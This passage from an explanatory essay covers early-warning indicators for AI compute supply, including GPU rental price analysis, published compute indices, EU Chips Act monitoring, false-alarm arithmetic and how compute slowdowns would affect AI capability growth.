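The figures also change after publication. 每日经济新闻's *美国9月全球供应链压力指数1.28，前值1.06* (2026) gave the August reading as 1.06, and 信報財經新聞's *紐約聯儲行指9月全球供應鏈壓力上升* (2026) reported that the New York Fed had revised it to 1.2. September's 1.28 was a rise of 0.22 from the original August figure, or 0.08 from the revised one. The record from December 2021 also changed, from 4.44 in July's reports to 4.43 in October's. Small changes like this are normal in a common-factor model, because each new month of data slightly alters the averages and weights for the whole history. A fair test of a composite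 has to use the figures that were available at the time.

### Removing demand from chip prices

The same method could separate supply from demand in the rental price of an AI chip. An analyst would use a measure of demand to predict the monthly change in the price, then treat the residual as a sign of tight or loose supply.

In an invented example, the one-year H100 price normally falls by 1.5% a month as the chip ages, and each 1% rise in AI companies' revenue adds 0.2 percentage points. If revenue grows by 10% in a month, the price should rise by 0.5%. If it rises by 5% instead, the residual is 4.5 percentage points, and something other than demand has probably made chips scarcer.

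Finding a good measure of demand is the hard part. The New York Fed uses new orders, which record what customers ask for even when factories can't deliver it. If the regression used AI companies' revenue instead, it would underestimate demand during a shortage, because a company that has run out of chips cannot sell more computing. Taiwanese export orders are a better measure, though buyers may place duplicate orders during a shortage.

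The method also needs many years of data. The New York Fed's economists had data from 1997 to 2021, or about 300 months for the longest series. Silicon Data's H100 index had about 19 months of data by the end of 2026. Estimating the effect of demand in three successive months from so few observations would leave very wide margins of error.

### Reading price and quantity together

Without a reliable regression, an analyst can still compare prices with quantities. The analyst should measure both against their recent trends, because H100 rental prices normally fall and chip deliveries normally grow.

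With small changes, two formulas estimate how far demand and supply have shifted. They use the same elasticities as the freight examples, with *p* for the price and *q* for the quantity, both in per cent above or below trend:

**Shift in demand = *q* + demand elasticity × *p***

**Shift in supply = *q* − supply elasticity × *p***

The table assumes that a 1% lower price raises demand by 1% and that a 1% higher price raises supply by only 0.1%.

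| Price | Quantity | Usual reading | Shift in demand | Shift in supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | +5% | Stronger demand | +15% | +4% |
| +10% | −5% | Supply shock | +5% | −6% |
| −10% | +5% | New supply | −5% | +6% |
| −10% | −5% | Weaker demand | −15% | −4% |

The usual readings are correct about the larger shift in every row, but in the two middle rows the other shift is almost as large. The result also depends on the elasticities. If the demand elasticity were 0.5, the whole change in the second row would come from supply.

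In March 2026 the one-year H100 price was 49% above its earlier trend, while estimates of new chip capacity showed no clear break. This suggests that the price rose mainly because of stronger demand. But the capacity estimates are very uncertain, so they could have missed a moderate fall in supply. This comparison was also impossible in March, because Nvidia did not report its sales for that quarter until late May. A price change can therefore appear about two months before the quantity data needed to help explain it are available.

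### Published compute indices

The closest thing to a published composite is the AI Build-Out Index from Closelook, a small website. It averages four sub-indices with equal weight, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In one 2026 reading, GPU rental was at 57, Taiwanese suppliers' revenue at 90, memory at 81, and chipmaking and test equipment at 63, for an average of 72.75.

Closelook leaves out any sub-index without a current reading and averages the rest. This avoids inventing a value, but it can move the index even when no reading has changed. If the Taiwanese figure arrived late, the other three would average 67, an apparent fall of nearly six points. The rental component has the same problem on a smaller scale, because Closelook also drops any part it can't measure and rescales the remaining weights. Carrying the last value forward, with a clear label, would avoid these jumps.

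A bigger weakness is that the index mixes prices with output. It is meant to show how tight the supply chain is, but it rises with record revenue at Taiwanese factories, which can mean that more hardware is on its way. The published history also had only 13 points, starting on 30 May 2026, far too few to test the index against later growth in compute.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) has a similar name but uses separate charts instead of one combined number. The charts show chips by owner, the chips that research papers mention, and the gigawatts that leading AI labs have contracted. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) divides the chips into deployed, installing and announced, which helps a forecaster avoid counting planned chips as working capacity. Many of the company figures are estimates or announced commitments, so they are more useful for comparing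 owners than for monthly warnings.

### The European Union's monitoring scheme

Governments have also tried to build early warning systems for chips. The European Union's Chips Act, in force since September 2023, created a system to monitor the semiconductor supply chain and respond to shortages. The system covers ordinary chips for hospitals, power grids and other essential services as well as advanced ones, so its record is evidence of how hard the data are to collect but is not a test of how well anyone can forecast AI scaling.

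The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes two sources of warnings. An internal system called SCAN uses customs data to track the products the EU depends on, and looks for sharp price rises or falls in imports. Companies can also report disruptions through an alert system that opened in 2023. The European Semiconductor Board, made up of member states' representatives, assesses the evidence. If a shortage threatens essential services, EU governments can declare a crisis, which lets the Commission demand information from companies and, in some cases, make factories prioritise urgent orders.

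The think tank interface pointed out that the planned indicators were broad and highly detailed, and needed expert knowledge and near real-time information. The Commission's evaluation suggests that this was too ambitious. Companies made little use of the alert system and relied on commercial networks for warnings. National authorities said firms were reluctant to take part because they did not know how officials would use their data. The Commission signed a contract for much of the remaining analytical work only in September 2025, two years after the law took effect.

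A real disruption soon followed in autumn 2025, when a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, left carmakers short of simple but essential chips. The Commission set up a task force of experts from eight member states to assess the situation, because coordinating all 27 would have been too slow. The Commission acknowledges that the case showed how little the EU knew about its own supply chains. By the end of the evaluation period, the EU had never declared a chip crisis, so it had tested its emergency powers only in a simulation.

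The Commission also kept most of its findings from industry, partly because it feared that a warning could set off panic buying and worsen a shortage. A public compute index could have the same effect. If it signaled a memory shortage, cloud companies might order early, and the index would then record a surge in orders that its own signal had caused.

In June 2026 the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) proposed a platform on which companies would share aggregated data without commercially sensitive details. Companies that join would not have to answer the Commission's separate requests for information, which gives them a reason to take part. However, aggregated data may hide a problem at a single supplier. The Commission also plans to produce a blueprint by mid-2027 for managing chip crises.

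### How often an alarm would be right

In a hypothetical example, a composite raises an alarm whenever its monthly score falls more than two standard deviations below average. If scores are normally distributed, the chance of a false alarm in an uneventful month is about 2.3%. If the months are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an uneventful year is about 24%.

Suppose a real slowdown begins in one year out of ten, and the composite detects 70% of them. Out of 1,000 years, 100 contain a slowdown, and the composite detects 70 of those. About 217 of the other 900 years have a false alarm. Only 70 of the about 287 alarms, or 24%, are correct.

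A stricter threshold makes each alarm more believable but misses more slowdowns. The next table assumes a slowdown lowers the composite by about 2.5 standard deviations for one month, which gives a detection rate of 70% in the first row.

| Threshold | False alarm in an uneventful year | Slowdowns detected | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 24% | 70% | 24% |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 7% | 51% | 44% |
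| 3 standard deviations | 1.6% | 32% | 69% |

The best threshold depends on what acting on an alarm would involve. An analyst who only has to order new satellite images can accept many false alarms, but a government that would change its policy needs stronger evidence.

A second source can make a weak alarm much more reliable. Suppose satellite images show stalled construction in 80% of real slowdowns and 20% of false alarms. Seeing stalled construction would then raise the chance that the alarm is right from 24% to 56%. The second source has to be independent of the first, so Taiwanese exports would add little to an alarm based on Korean memory exports.

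These results are sensitive to how often real slowdowns occur. If a slowdown began in three years out of ten, 55% of alarms at the lowest threshold would be correct. Nobody knows the true frequency for AI computing, since its short record contains no contraction.

### How long a gradual slowdown takes to show

A sudden break is easier to detect than a gradual change in the growth rate. Suppose a series that has been tripling every year starts doubling instead. Its monthly growth drops by about 0.034 in logs. If the noise in monthly growth is independent from month to month, the average over many months becomes steadily more precise, and the difference reaches two standard errors after:

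**Months needed = (2 × monthly noise ÷ difference in monthly growth)²**

With monthly noise of 0.10, this takes about 35 months, by which time the series would be about 69% lower than if it had kept tripling. With noise of 0.05, it takes about 9 months, and the series would be about 26% lower.

Averaging four independent series that each have noise of 0.10 would reduce the noise to 0.05, which could cut the wait from 35 months to 9. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the noise would fall only to 0.079 and the wait to 22 months. Adding a series that mostly repeats the others therefore helps little.

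The length of the wait depends on the kind of noise as well as its size. If the noise comes only from deliveries that slip from one month to the next, a low month precedes a high one, the errors largely cancel, and the wait falls from 35 months to about 6. Persistent errors, such as those caused by a long rise in memory prices, lengthen the wait. If each month's error had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous month's, the wait would exceed eight years.

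The formula also assumes that the analyst knows the old growth rate exactly. If that rate comes from only 35 months of data with noise of 0.10, its uncertainty alone is large enough that no amount of new data can bring the difference to two standard errors.

A composite that tracks additions to total installed compute should catch an abrupt slowdown in growth far sooner than a gradual one. A drop from tripling to doubling would immediately reduce the compute added each month by about 37%, or 0.46 in logs. That is more than four times the monthly noise of 0.10, so a timely series of chip deliveries could show it within a month or two.

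### From compute to capability

Even a correct alarm shows only that the growth of compute has changed. To estimate the effect on AI progress, a forecaster needs to know how strongly capability responds to compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places results from different benchmarks on one capability scale, so that models of different sizes and dates can be compared. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an elasticity of about 6.5, drawing on Epoch AI's work with such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that value, doubling the compute used to train a model adds about 4.5 points to its score, and a tenfold increase adds about 15.

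In this calculation, better algorithms count as extra compute, so a training method that needs half the compute for the same result is equivalent to doubling the hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how many points a year the index would gain if training compute grew threefold or twofold.

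| Yearly algorithmic gain | Threefold compute | Twofold compute | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 4.5 | 37% |
| 3 times | 14.3 | 11.6 | 18% |
| 60 times | 33.8 | 31.1 | 8% |

A dramatic slowdown in shipments might thus slow capability gains by only 8% to 18%. A 60-fold gain per year would also make compute a minor factor.

These reductions may be too small because the calculation behind them treats algorithmic progress as separate from compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that the calculation works only if an algorithmic improvement is worth the same at every scale. If some improvements help mainly in very large training runs, slower growth in compute would also delay their benefits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not settle whether any do, because it had too few suitable models across a wide range of training compute.

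Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a possible period of very fast AI progress, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. If research compute unexpectedly doubled over a year instead of tripling, it would end the year a third below its expected level, and under that assumption progress would be 18% slower.

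The model also divides each month's compute between serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. A company can therefore offset a shortage by moving chips between these uses. Suppose it expected 100 units of compute, with 50 for customers, 40 for capabilities research and 10 for safety research, but received only 90. Taking the missing 10 units from customers would keep capabilities research at full speed, while taking them from capabilities research would slow its progress by about 13%.

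Moving chips from research to serving customers can slow progress while every physical signal is rising. A company with a sudden surge of customers might use all its new chips, and some of its research chips, to serve them. Shipments, power use and rental prices would all look strong.

The boundary between serving models and research is also becoming less clear, because AI systems now do part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the effective number of AI researchers as the compute available to run models, multiplied by an adjustment for model quality. With a third less compute to run them, there would be a third fewer AI researchers of the same quality. Better models could make up the difference, so the size of this workforce can't be estimated from installed compute alone.

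Capabilities could speed up sharply even if compute keeps growing at the same rate. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute doubles every six months throughout, but progress accelerates because more capable models do better research. Going from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes about 18 months at full speed, and the second half of that path takes only about 3 of those months. These figures come from a model with assumed values. In this scenario, a composite of chips, buildings and power would show steady growth throughout.
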